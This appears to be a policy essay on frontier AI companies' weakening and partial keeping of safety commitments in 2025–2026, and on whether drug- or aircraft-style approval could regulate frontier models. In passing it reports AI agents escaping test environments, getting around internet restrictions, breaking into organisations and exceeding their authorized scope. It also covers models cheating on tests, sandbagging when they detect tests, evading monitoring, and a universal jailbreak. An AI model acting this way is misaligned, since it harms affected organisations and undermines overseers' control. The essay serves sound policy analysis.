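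Roughly a dozen of the 20 met the deadline, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI published only a draft framework for future models and promised a final version within three months. It missed that date too and finished the framework in August 2025. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, counted 12 companies with such frameworks in early 2026. This suggests that few of the companies that missed the deadline had published one by then.

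### Late safety reports

The companies had told the White House that they would publish a report with each significant new model. In 2025 several of these reports came late or not at all.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published its first short safety document about three weeks later. Google explained that the early release was experimental. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its safety report six weeks later.

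Google and OpenAI explained this using definitions of "experimental" and "frontier" that they controlled, and neither blamed competition. But in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, when it had once allowed months. People familiar with the testing attributed the change to competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Both explanations could be true, since competitive pressure gives a company more reason to automate.

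Since California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a large developer that publishes such a report late has risked a fine as well as embarrassment.

### Exceptions for competitors

Companies began writing exceptions for competition into their safety frameworks well before 2026. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a narrow exception under which the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Later versions and other companies' frameworks had broader exceptions.

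| Framework | What a competitor's conduct could change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions | An extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones | Admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Whether it follows its own framework may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | None stated |
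| Meta, 2025 | The strictest threshold covers only models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a competitor's equally dangerous model could take Meta's below it | None stated |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it adds little risk, stay more protective than the competitor |

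OpenAI's conditions are the most careful in the table. An announcement would at least let outsiders object, and a promise to stay safer than the worst competitor limits how far standards can fall.

The weak point is judging each developer by the risk it adds, because small additions can accumulate. Suppose the first developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards raises the annual chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, and each later release adds only 0.1 percentage points because most malicious users already have what they need. Every later developer could truthfully call its contribution small, but five of them would together add half a percentage point, five times the original 0.1% risk.

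### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the last. If a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic had to put the matching safeguards in place before continuing.

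Anthropic's policy worked as intended at least once. In May 2025 the company could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices make biological weapons, so it released the model with ASL-3 protections. These included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop them.

But the company had also loosened its requirements. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. On May 14, about a week before Opus 4 came out, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic's reason was that the dangers at this level didn't depend much on theft by employees. Critics suspected that it had made the change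 for convenience, and a forum post that month was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but stopped committing to the much stronger ones that the old policy implied for future models. For example, protection against theft by governments became a recommendation for the whole industry.

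Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one pauses while others go on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow AI development without help from regulators.

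Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. It had expected the thresholds to show clearly when a model became dangerous, so that it could persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead its models entered a "zone of ambiguity", in which they passed quick tests of biological knowledge but nobody could show that the real danger was high. A long laboratory trial didn't resolve the question, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since the research organisation RAND had judged that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

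Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, emphasised mistakes in the original design. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025. He thought the best targets are ambitious but achievable, and that Anthropic could not protect a model from the most capable governments within two years without stopping development, perhaps for years. He also thought the threat of a pause was distorting Anthropic's judgment. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could cripple the company, its staff would feel enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions so far, but he had felt the pressure.

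That argument is a serious one. IndyMac's supervisor faced a similar temptation when it let the bank backdate new capital to stay above a capital threshold. But the company could instead have let someone outside it decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, which would have kept the promise and reduced the conflict of interest.

### What now depends on competitors

Anthropic replaced the pause with promises that apply in particular competitive situations. The first two rows below concern only models past its automated-research threshold.

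| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | It will delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can show that its risks are contained | It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything |

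None of these rows covers the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for, in which a close competitor has poor safeguards. In that situation, the company promises mainly to explain its decisions. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks other developers create, it must publish what it knows about their safeguards and describe its efforts to get governments to act. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

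The burden of proof also favors continuing. Anthropic must delay only if it has "clear evidence" of a lead or "strong evidence" that every competitor is being careful. Competitors keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic will often have neither. Williams and Freund describe how this reverses the old policy, under which Anthropic started with demanding safeguards and might lower them if others were careless. Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it is clearly ahead.

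Since April 2026, the policy has included a statement that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, but it does not commit the company to doing so.

### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and after 2024 the exception for competitors was fairly broad. Karnofsky says he never regarded the policy as a binding promise to pause even if competitors did not, and he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it was one.

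Others understood Anthropic's policy as a much firmer commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since replied that he meant the conditions were clear, not that they would never change. Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing. He argues that people supported the company, or took jobs there, because of these assurances, and that breaking them will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another.

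Not all of the critics think Anthropic should have kept the promise. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people who break promises should be held accountable. Zvi prefers an open retreat from a commitment to a quiet one on the day of a release.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three choices: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and invoke the exception when it mattered, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third. They also value the new risk reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. But the company still writes the reports and chooses its own goals, which they compare to grading its own homework. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added openness. They also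 argue that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

"Broken promise" seems a fair description of what Anthropic's staff told people, but too strong for what the company wrote. The Seoul commitments make its position more awkward, because Anthropic promised there not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, and those commitments did not include the exception in its own policy.

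### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic's retreat made it look unlikely that a leading company would slow down voluntarily. Within months, two of them did.

| Month | What stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until August 28 | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests |
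| September | OpenAI paused the remaining training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models | An agent had got around internet restrictions during training |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope |
| November | Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models | It wanted safety and security measures to keep pace with development |

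The first four pauses followed misbehavior by the companies' own models. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

Anthropic's November pause is different because no single incident appears to have prompted it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay on November 30. The reason for it is close to the one that would have required a pause under the 2023 policy, so Anthropic was acting partly as if that promise still applied, nine months after dropping it.

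Karnofsky had expected a company that paused alone to look alarmist and to help its competitors raise money and recruit. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors may have thought that a pause reduced the risk of an expensive accident, or may have been reacting to something else in the essay. A pause on general release also hurts a company less than a pause in development, because Anthropic could still train new models and use them in its own research. It would give up some sales without necessarily falling behind.

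In the spring, Zvi promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. In early December, it was too soon to say whether this pause would qualify.

### Calls to slow down together

The two companies have also asked for help with the collective action problem. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination among developers on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. But ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

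Safety commitments are easy to make until keeping them requires a company to stop development. The companies made commitments on evaluators, but they did not agree on a pace of development or on how to measure it. Anthropic's October 19 roadmap includes a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was already taking toward them. Amodei wrote that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Anthropic had concluded in February that it could not rely on willingness alone.

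### Incidents, lawsuits and politics

Legal pressure on the companies grew in the same months. A senator opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, and the Federal Trade Commission confirmed at the end of that month that it was examining the industry, but OpenAI's first pause came before either became public. California sued OpenAI in November, too late to explain any of its pauses. The suit might have influenced Anthropic, which paused two weeks after it was filed and whose models had also broken into other organisations, but there is no evidence that it did.

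President Trump said in September that he would never "stifle" AI, although his administration had cut off public access to Claude Fable 5 in June. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) calls the cutoff a "White House shutdown". Anthropic didn't choose it, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the company restrains itself.

Nolan writes that the November announcement came as Anthropic faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, "once counted as its closest ally". Such criticism could make a pause more attractive, especially to a company that recruits from that community.

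Of these pressures, the incidents are the most likely cause of the pauses. They came first, the companies cited them, and the measures addressed the specific failures. For example, OpenAI stopped the kinds of training and tool use in which its agents had escaped. A company that only wanted to please politicians could have chosen something more visible and less disruptive.

### Did competition cause the retreat?

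AI companies have clearly weakened some commitments. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a promise to pause that its 2026 policy does not, and both policies are public. OpenAI explicitly allowed itself to adjust its safeguards. But the evidence doesn't show a general decline. Anthropic's existing protections stayed in place, its reports now cover more models, and no study has tracked the White House commitments over time.

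Anthropic cited competition as a reason in the introduction to its new policy, as did Kaplan, and it is the only reason OpenAI gave for its exception. Duffy and Eadicicco, in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, summarised Anthropic's change as a response to competition. But Anthropic gave several reasons, and Karnofsky put the flaws in the old design first. Companies gave different reasons, or none, for the late reports.

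It is harder to establish whether competition caused the change. Pressure from the Pentagon is another possible explanation. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* points out that the new policy appeared on the same day as reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pressing Anthropic to give the military unrestrained use of Claude. But that dispute was about how the military could use existing models, and dropping the promise to pause didn't give Hegseth what he wanted. Karnofsky had also been working on the change for a year.

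Anthropic's other reasons are more plausible, but they are hard to separate from competition. Security against the most capable governments might take years to build. A developer without competitors could wait that long, but Anthropic thought it couldn't. Similarly, a developer can stop to investigate an ambiguous test result if a delay would do it little harm, but it has a reason to continue if a competitor is close behind. Competition probably made each of the other problems worse.

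A developer with no competitors would still lose sales during a pause, and its investors would still want a return, so some of what people call competitive pressure is just the wish to make money. The only direct evidence about motives comes from the companies and their staff. Blaming competitors is more flattering to them than saying they wanted the revenue, which is a reason to discount that explanation somewhat.

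The pauses show that competition doesn't determine every decision. OpenAI stopped training and shelved a model despite strong competitors, and so far Anthropic has been willing to hold back new models too. But most of the pauses came after a model had already escaped a test or broken into someone else's computers, and the August ones lasted only weeks. The promise that Anthropic dropped was meant for longer pauses, prompted by a danger that had not yet appeared. No company is yet known to have paused in that way while a competitor pulled ahead.

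## Could approval on the drug or aircraft model govern frontier AI?

A government that doesn't want to rely on companies to hold back dangerous models could use approval regulation, which bars a company from using or selling a product until a government body has accepted evidence from required tests. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, and he compared this to drug review. According to Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, the White House later appeared to soften that position.

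Some parts of the drug and aircraft approval systems would suit AI well, especially an outside check before dangerous testing begins. The main difficulty is that nobody can yet say which test results would prove a frontier model safe.

### The case for approval

Approval would ease the collective action problem, because a careful company would no longer fall behind for meeting a standard that applied to everyone.

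Approval would also move the burden of proof to the developer. In an interview, *An FDA for AI?* (Hendrix, 2023), Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute notes that when Britain's AI institute gets early access to a model, its staff have to find the dangers. A drug company has to show the FDA that its product is safe. This difference matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. For example, METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gave three incompatible results, and under approval OpenAI would have had to resolve the uncertainty or accept limits on the release.

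*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains how approval changes a company's incentives. The company runs more tests than it otherwise would, because the regulator usually requires stronger evidence than the company needs to satisfy itself. It also has a reason to behave well now if its profits depend on getting the next product approved. That incentive could be strong in AI, where new models soon overtake old ones.

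The most detailed design is Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which borrows mainly from the FAA. It requires approval before large-scale training and again before deployment. Salvador thinks the aircraft process fits because aircraft and AI developers both spend heavily to produce a prototype that engineers can test before it is sold.

### One model at two gates

Suppose that a company called Northgate plans a model, N1, that will take 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train. (The company, the model and its results are invented.) Salvador's process covers any plan above 10²⁶ operations, so Northgate must apply to a new federal agency for permission to train. The application has five parts:

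1. A full description of the model, its training data and where Northgate intends to offer it.
2. A timetable showing how many operations each stage of training will use.
3. Predictions of how N1 will score on particular tests at several points during training, with a range for each.
4. Safety measures for the training run, strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than predicted.
5. Evidence that the data centers can keep out thieves of a stated level of skill.

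A board of agency officials and independent experts examines the predictions and checks the precautions. Approval is required this early partly because a trained model can be stolen. The model is a computer file, and a thief who copies it gets the benefit of the training without paying for it.

Northgate then starts training N1 and tests unfinished versions. Suppose it predicted that N1 would complete 30% to 40% of a set of hacking tasks halfway through training, but N1 completes 55%. Northgate must revise its later predictions. If it now predicts a much more dangerous model, it must strengthen its security, and the board can pause the run. This gives Northgate a reason to predict accurately, because it would pay for needless precautions if it guessed too high and risk a pause if it guessed too low. But some abilities appear suddenly, so even an honest company may predict wrongly.

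While training continues, the agency draws up requirements for N1, and Northgate proposes tests to show that N1 meets each of them. The FAA works in a similar way. It sets how steeply an airliner must be able to climb after takeoff, for example, and it added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380. Salvador doesn't attempt a complete list for AI, which he says would probably be longer than his whole report. The requirements for N1 might include the following.

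| Requirement | Northgate's evidence | The agency's check |
|---|---|---|
| N1 doesn't significantly help novices make a biological weapon | A trial comparing novices with and without N1 on harmless stand-in tasks | Its own experts try to defeat the safeguards |
| Members of the public can't use N1 to attack well-defended networks | Hacking tests in a sealed environment, with and without safeguards | It inspects the environment and runs tests that Northgate hasn't seen |
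| N1 doesn't evade its developer's monitoring | Training records, logs of internal use, and tests that give N1 a chance to cheat | It examines the model itself and a sample of the logs |

At the second gate, the agency reviews the results and repeats a random sample of the tests without telling Northgate which ones. If Northgate faked 5 of 200 results and the agency repeats 20 tests, it has a 41% chance of picking at least one of the fakes. Repeating 40 raises the chance to 68%. But if Northgate faked only one crucial result, 40 random repeats would have a 20% chance of including it, so the agency should always repeat the most important tests.

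If N1 fails a requirement, Northgate can change the model and repeat many of the tests. It can also ask to release N1 more narrowly, perhaps without letting it operate users' computers. An approval states where and how Northgate may offer N1. After approval, Northgate must report incidents and retest N1 as people find better ways to use it. The agency can inspect the company, fine it or withdraw the approval.

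### What the design leaves unsolved

Salvador rates five of the problems facing his design as "deep", meaning that approval can't succeed without much more work on them. The five are secret use of unapproved models, writing a complete list of requirements, showing that a model meets those requirements, the declining value of compute as a filter, and the effect on America's lead in AI.

Northgate might be tempted to copy N1 as soon as training ended and let its engineers use the copy secretly while the agency was still deciding. It could also submit one model and release another. Volkswagen did something similar with about 11 million diesel vehicles, whose software reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators found out in 2015, when an employee defied his supervisors and told them, which is why Salvador wants strong protection for whistleblowers. An AI developer could train a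 model to perform badly unless the user enters a password. A model that can detect tests might also perform below its ability during them without anyone at the company intending it.

The likely workload has grown since Salvador wrote in 2024. His threshold excluded every model then in existence, and he expected each developer to release a new generation every one to two years. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 about three months after Fable 5. An agency that took six months to review each version would fall behind at that pace. It could limit each review to what had changed, but the 737 MAX shows that a regulator can approve many changes without seeing their combined effect.

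### Where Carpenter and Ezell see a poor fit

Carpenter and Ezell describe several conditions that make approval workable for drugs. The FDA knows what the product is and which company is responsible for it. It can usually find out that a trial is taking place, and doctors know many of the harms to look for. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

The product is hard to define. If a customer retrains N1 on biology papers or connects it to laboratory equipment, its risks change, but it is unclear whether it becomes a new product that needs its own approval. The customer may know too little about the original model to test the new version properly, and Northgate may not know what the customer has done. Modifications also make evidence harder to combine. The FDA can pool data from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but regulators may learn little about one modified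 model from an incident involving another.

The probabilities are also unknown. Sometimes analysts can name a possible harm but have no sound basis for estimating how likely it is, and sometimes nobody has thought of the harm yet. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing to the financial stress tests conducted before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Testers who try to make a model misbehave have the same limitation, because they look for dangers that people have already imagined.

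The risks of AI can also spread far beyond the user. A model that fails its tests may be valuable to criminals because it is dangerous, whereas a drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and few people would want to steal it. Harm from a model trained in one country could reach people in many others, so Carpenter and Ezell think similar rules across countries matter much more for AI than for medicine.

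They think the two greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing the tests and restrictions and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Enforcement is imperfect even for drugs. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do post-approval studies.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for frontier AI. A 1906 law let federal officials act against bad medicines only after they went on sale, and the modern approval system developed over decades as scientists learned how to run trials. AI rules could develop similarly, with registration, incident reports and early evaluations giving officials the experience to design better tests. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe might happen before regulators have learned enough to prevent it.

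Evaluators have learned a good deal since 2024. Companies have published capability thresholds, and government and private evaluators now test many models before release. But the best models have become harder to measure, because evaluators are running out of tasks that are difficult enough and the models cheat more on tests. The second obstacle is therefore smaller but still there.

### Testing the analogy

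| What the regulator relies on | Drug | Airliner | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated use | A disease, a dose and a type of patient | Flight within set limits | Almost any task involving text or software |
| A stable product | The same molecule in every pill | An approved design with controlled changes | Developers update it and customers add tools |
| Something to count | Patients | Flight hours | Test runs and conversations |
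| A comparison | A placebo or an existing treatment | Earlier airplanes | People doing the same task without the model |
| Known ways to fail | Liver damage and other familiar harms | Failures of engines, sensors and structures | Some known, others not yet imagined |
| Natural behavior during tests | Yes | Yes | Not always, because the model may recognise a test |
| A way to withdraw it | Recall | Grounding | Easy if the company runs it, impossible once anyone can download it |

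AI testers have some advantages over drug researchers. They can run thousands of identical copies of a model without exposing volunteers to a catastrophic danger. An AI company could quickly run the 30,000 failure-free trials needed, by the rule of three, to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

This calculation assumes that future cases resemble the tests. But AI safeguards face attackers, who look for unusual cases and share what works, while a drug's side effects involve no such search. A safeguard could block all 30,000 test requests and then fail almost every time against a new trick, known as a jailbreak. Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 before its launch, according to *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026).

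Controlled trials can test for some dangers. Researchers can randomly assign novices to work with or without a model and compare how well the two groups do laboratory work. But they have to use harmless tasks as a substitute for making a weapon. Drug regulators also rely on substitutes, as when they approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumors, but they can later check whether patients who took it lived longer. AI regulators can't check their substitute in the same way unless someone attempts an attack.

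The FAA's approach to airborne software would be hard to apply to frontier AI, although it may seem the closest precedent. The FAA judges this software by how carefully engineers developed it rather than by a failure rate, and those engineers can trace each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. Nobody wrote a frontier model's parameters one by one, and researchers can explain only part of what those parameters do.

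### Can safety cases fill the gap?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers already write them for railways, submarines and air traffic control. Salvador suggests using one when no single test can show that a model meets a requirement. The writer starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence supports each one.

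Northgate might claim that releasing N1 to the public won't lead to a biological catastrophe. It could support this by arguing that N1 gives novices little help, that its safeguards block most dangerous requests, and that staff would notice and stop anyone who got past the safeguards. A reviewer can then challenge each of these arguments separately.

Suppose that each of these three protections has a 5% chance of failing in a serious attempt. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

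0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000

But if there is also a 2% chance that one jailbreak defeats both the safeguards and the monitoring, the chance that everything fails rises to about 1 in 900. Aircraft engineers look for common causes of failure for the same reason, and they have accident records to help them.

A long argument can also be doubtful even when each of its claims is very likely to be true. Salvador describes a proposal to give each claim in a safety case a probability and combine them. If a safety case needed 100 independent claims to be true and each had a 99.7% probability, the chance that all were true would be only 74%. The probabilities would also come largely from experts' judgment.

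A safety case is most convincing when a model clearly lacks a dangerous ability. Once the model has it, the argument depends on safeguards that people will try to defeat, and eventually on how the model behaves when it isn't monitored. A regulator can use a safety case to see exactly where the evidence is weak, but the safety case can't supply the missing evidence.

### Delay and lost benefits

Critics argue that approval delays can cause deaths. Thierer and Chilson, in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, cite heart drugs called beta blockers, which reached Americans years after Europeans, and estimates of thousands of deaths a year from such delays. A general-purpose model could help doctors, scientists and many other people at once, so delaying it might do even more harm. Castro adds that the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft, whereas companies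 often develop models in months.

Much of the time needed to bring a new drug or aircraft to market goes into development and testing, and Carpenter and Ezell regard the required experiments, rather than the regulator's decision, as the main burden. Most AI tests are faster than human trials. Salvador also proposes saving time by planning the tests during training and checking results as they arrive. A law could also set a deadline for the regulator's decision, as the FDA's fee agreements do.

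A rough calculation shows when a short delay is worthwhile. Suppose N1 would bring $20 billion more in benefits each year than existing models. A 60-day review would postpone about $3.3 billion of that. The delay would be worth it if the review reduced the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by at least 0.33 percentage points. Someone who thinks N1 has a 2% chance of causing such a catastrophe may accept the delay, while someone who puts the chance at 0.01% won't. Much of the dispute about delay is therefore about how likely catastrophe is.

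### Political favor and free speech

An agency that can block a company's products can use that power to punish the company. Castro argues that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up all the company's frontier models. Under such a system, companies would compete for officials' approval as well as for customers.

Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, shares this fear and warns that companies could capture the regulator. But after the suspension of Claude Fable 5, he concluded that the White House's informal process was in some ways worse than an FDA for AI. A formal system would require technical grounds and published reasons, let companies appeal, and let Congress define the regulator's powers. He still opposes FDA-style approval, but his comparison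 is the best answer to the charge of favoritism, because officials can create an informal approval process even when no formal one exists.

The protection that formal rules give companies would depend on who runs the agency. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. A president could replace officials who applied the rules faithfully. Courts could still overturn a decision that broke the rules, but a ruling a year later would be little use to a company whose model was already out of date.

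Another objection concerns free speech. Castro compares AI models to publications, which generally don't need government approval in the United States. Thierer and Chilson think a drug-style approval process for tools that generate speech could be an unconstitutional prior restraint. A federal appeals panel accepted a similar argument in 1999, when it ruled that licensing the export of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, but the court later withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case.

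Supporters can reply that an agent breaking into a hospital's network is acting, not expressing an opinion, and that approval could be limited to such dangers. Salvador's design, however, would also let the agency set requirements on bias and misinformation, so officials might have to judge what a model says about disputed subjects. China's pre-release checks already involve such judgments. A regulator that tested only for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would be easier to defend.

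### Incumbents and foreign competitors

Thierer and Chilson warn that large companies can pay for lawyers and withstand delays, while startups, university laboratories and open-source developers can't. Dunlop, cited in Hendrix, replies that the cost of data and computing power may already be pushing the industry toward a few large companies. He adds that Europe's drug regulator has an office to help small businesses and may charge them lower fees. A high compute threshold would exempt most startups from approval.

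This reply doesn't work for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Northgate could promise to monitor N1's users and withdraw the model if something went wrong, but a developer that published its model could promise neither. The agency would have to assess such a model as if every attacker would remove the safeguards, and it would probably refuse to approve models above some level of capability. People who value open models would reasonably see this as a ban.

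Foreign competition raises a similar problem. Castro expects other countries to keep producing frontier models and publishing some of them online, so American companies would bear the costs of approval while determined criminals got similar tools elsewhere. An approval requirement could keep a foreign company from selling an unapproved model in the United States, but it couldn't stop people from downloading one. It could still delay criminals' access to the most capable models if those were American, and its security rules would make American models harder to steal.

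Other countries might also adopt similar rules, as Europe did when it moved its weaker drug standards toward the American ones. Merlin Stein, Dunlop's coauthor on a report about the FDA, says that regulators with similar standards can accept one another's approvals, which gave countries such as India a reason to raise their own standards. A country could sell more medicine by matching foreign standards, but one that wants AI for its armed forces or spies may not care about foreign approval.

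### Other ways to organise the check

Thierer and Chilson want the government to support voluntary testing, and Castro wants Congress to give CAISI more money for it. Voluntary testing would take companies little time, but it would leave the government without a lawful way to act on a bad result. Several designs fall between voluntary testing and approval. The table assumes that six large developers release 24 covered models a year, and the staffing figures are illustrations rather than forecasts.

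| Design | What outsiders judge | Specialists needed | Internal use | Foreign and open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government approval | Whether the company has shown that the model is safe | 144, with 12 people spending six months on each model | Covered, but secret use is hard to detect | Can block sales but not downloads |
| Licensed private verifiers | Whether safeguards are good enough | 90, with 15 at each developer all year | Covered continuously | Can cover foreign companies that sell in the country |
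| Industry-funded body | Dangerous capabilities before release | 24, with 12 people spending a month on each model | Missed unless the rules include it | Could make testing a condition of sale |
| Audit of the company's own framework | Whether the company followed its own rules | 12, with 8 people spending three months at each developer | Covered only if the framework covers it | Little effect abroad |
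| Liability with insurance | The insurer judges the risk beforehand, and a court judges fault afterward | 4, with 4 people spending two months at each developer, plus courts | Covered if it harms outsiders | Hard to trace the harm or collect damages |
| Scrutiny after incidents | What went wrong and whether it could recur | 20, with 10 people spending two months on each of 12 incidents | Covered if companies must report near misses | Depends on foreign companies' cooperation |

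Even the highest figure is far below the FDA's roughly 18,000 staff or the more than 60,000 bank examiners Carpenter and Ezell count across American government. But people who can evaluate frontier models are much scarcer than bank examiners.

Licensed verifiers, as in the FRONTIER Act, could follow a model from training through internal use. This suits AI better than a single review before release, because the company keeps changing the model and may use it internally for months before releasing it. But Gujarat's experience with pollution auditors suggests that the government should assign the verifiers or regularly repeat their tests.

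An industry-funded body could hire quickly and pay well, but companies might influence its standards. Gadinis would instead have an independent board write the standards and auditors check that companies follow them. His model is international accounting, where the profession set up its own standards committee in 1973 and reformers separated the standard-setters from the industry in 2001. Since 2009, securities regulators have been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

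This design would make political interference harder. But accountants took 28 years to get an independent board, and they were writing rules for measuring profits, which they already understood fairly well. An AI board would have to write standards for dangers that scientists can't yet measure. Audits of a company's own framework avoid that problem, but they let the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

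Liability needs the fewest officials and leaves each company free to choose its own precautions. Insurers can also inspect a company and charge a careless one more, as the nuclear industry's insurer does. But premiums would fall far short of the expected damage from the largest disasters. If N1 had a 0.1% annual chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year. An insurer that covered only the first $10 billion would expect to pay $10 million a year, or 1% of the expected loss. Lawmakers could make liability more effective for smaller accidents, but it can't be the main protection against a catastrophe that would bankrupt both the company and its insurer.

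Scrutiny after incidents sends scarce investigators where something has gone wrong. It would have been appropriate in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI's models were already escaping their test environments. But it requires that companies report incidents and face penalties for failing to do so, and it can't help if the first serious incident is the catastrophe.

These designs can be combined. Medicine has approval, lawsuits and incident reports, and the existence of one doesn't make the others pointless.

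### What transfers and what doesn't

The review before a first human trial transfers best to frontier AI. Regulators can judge whether a trial is too dangerous to start without knowing that the drug is safe. Similarly, an outsider can check whether a test environment is sealed and whether anyone is monitoring it, even if nobody can say how dangerous the model inside will become. Inspectors know how to assess the buildings, networks and staff involved. This kind of review would also have applied in July 2026, when a review before release would have come too late.

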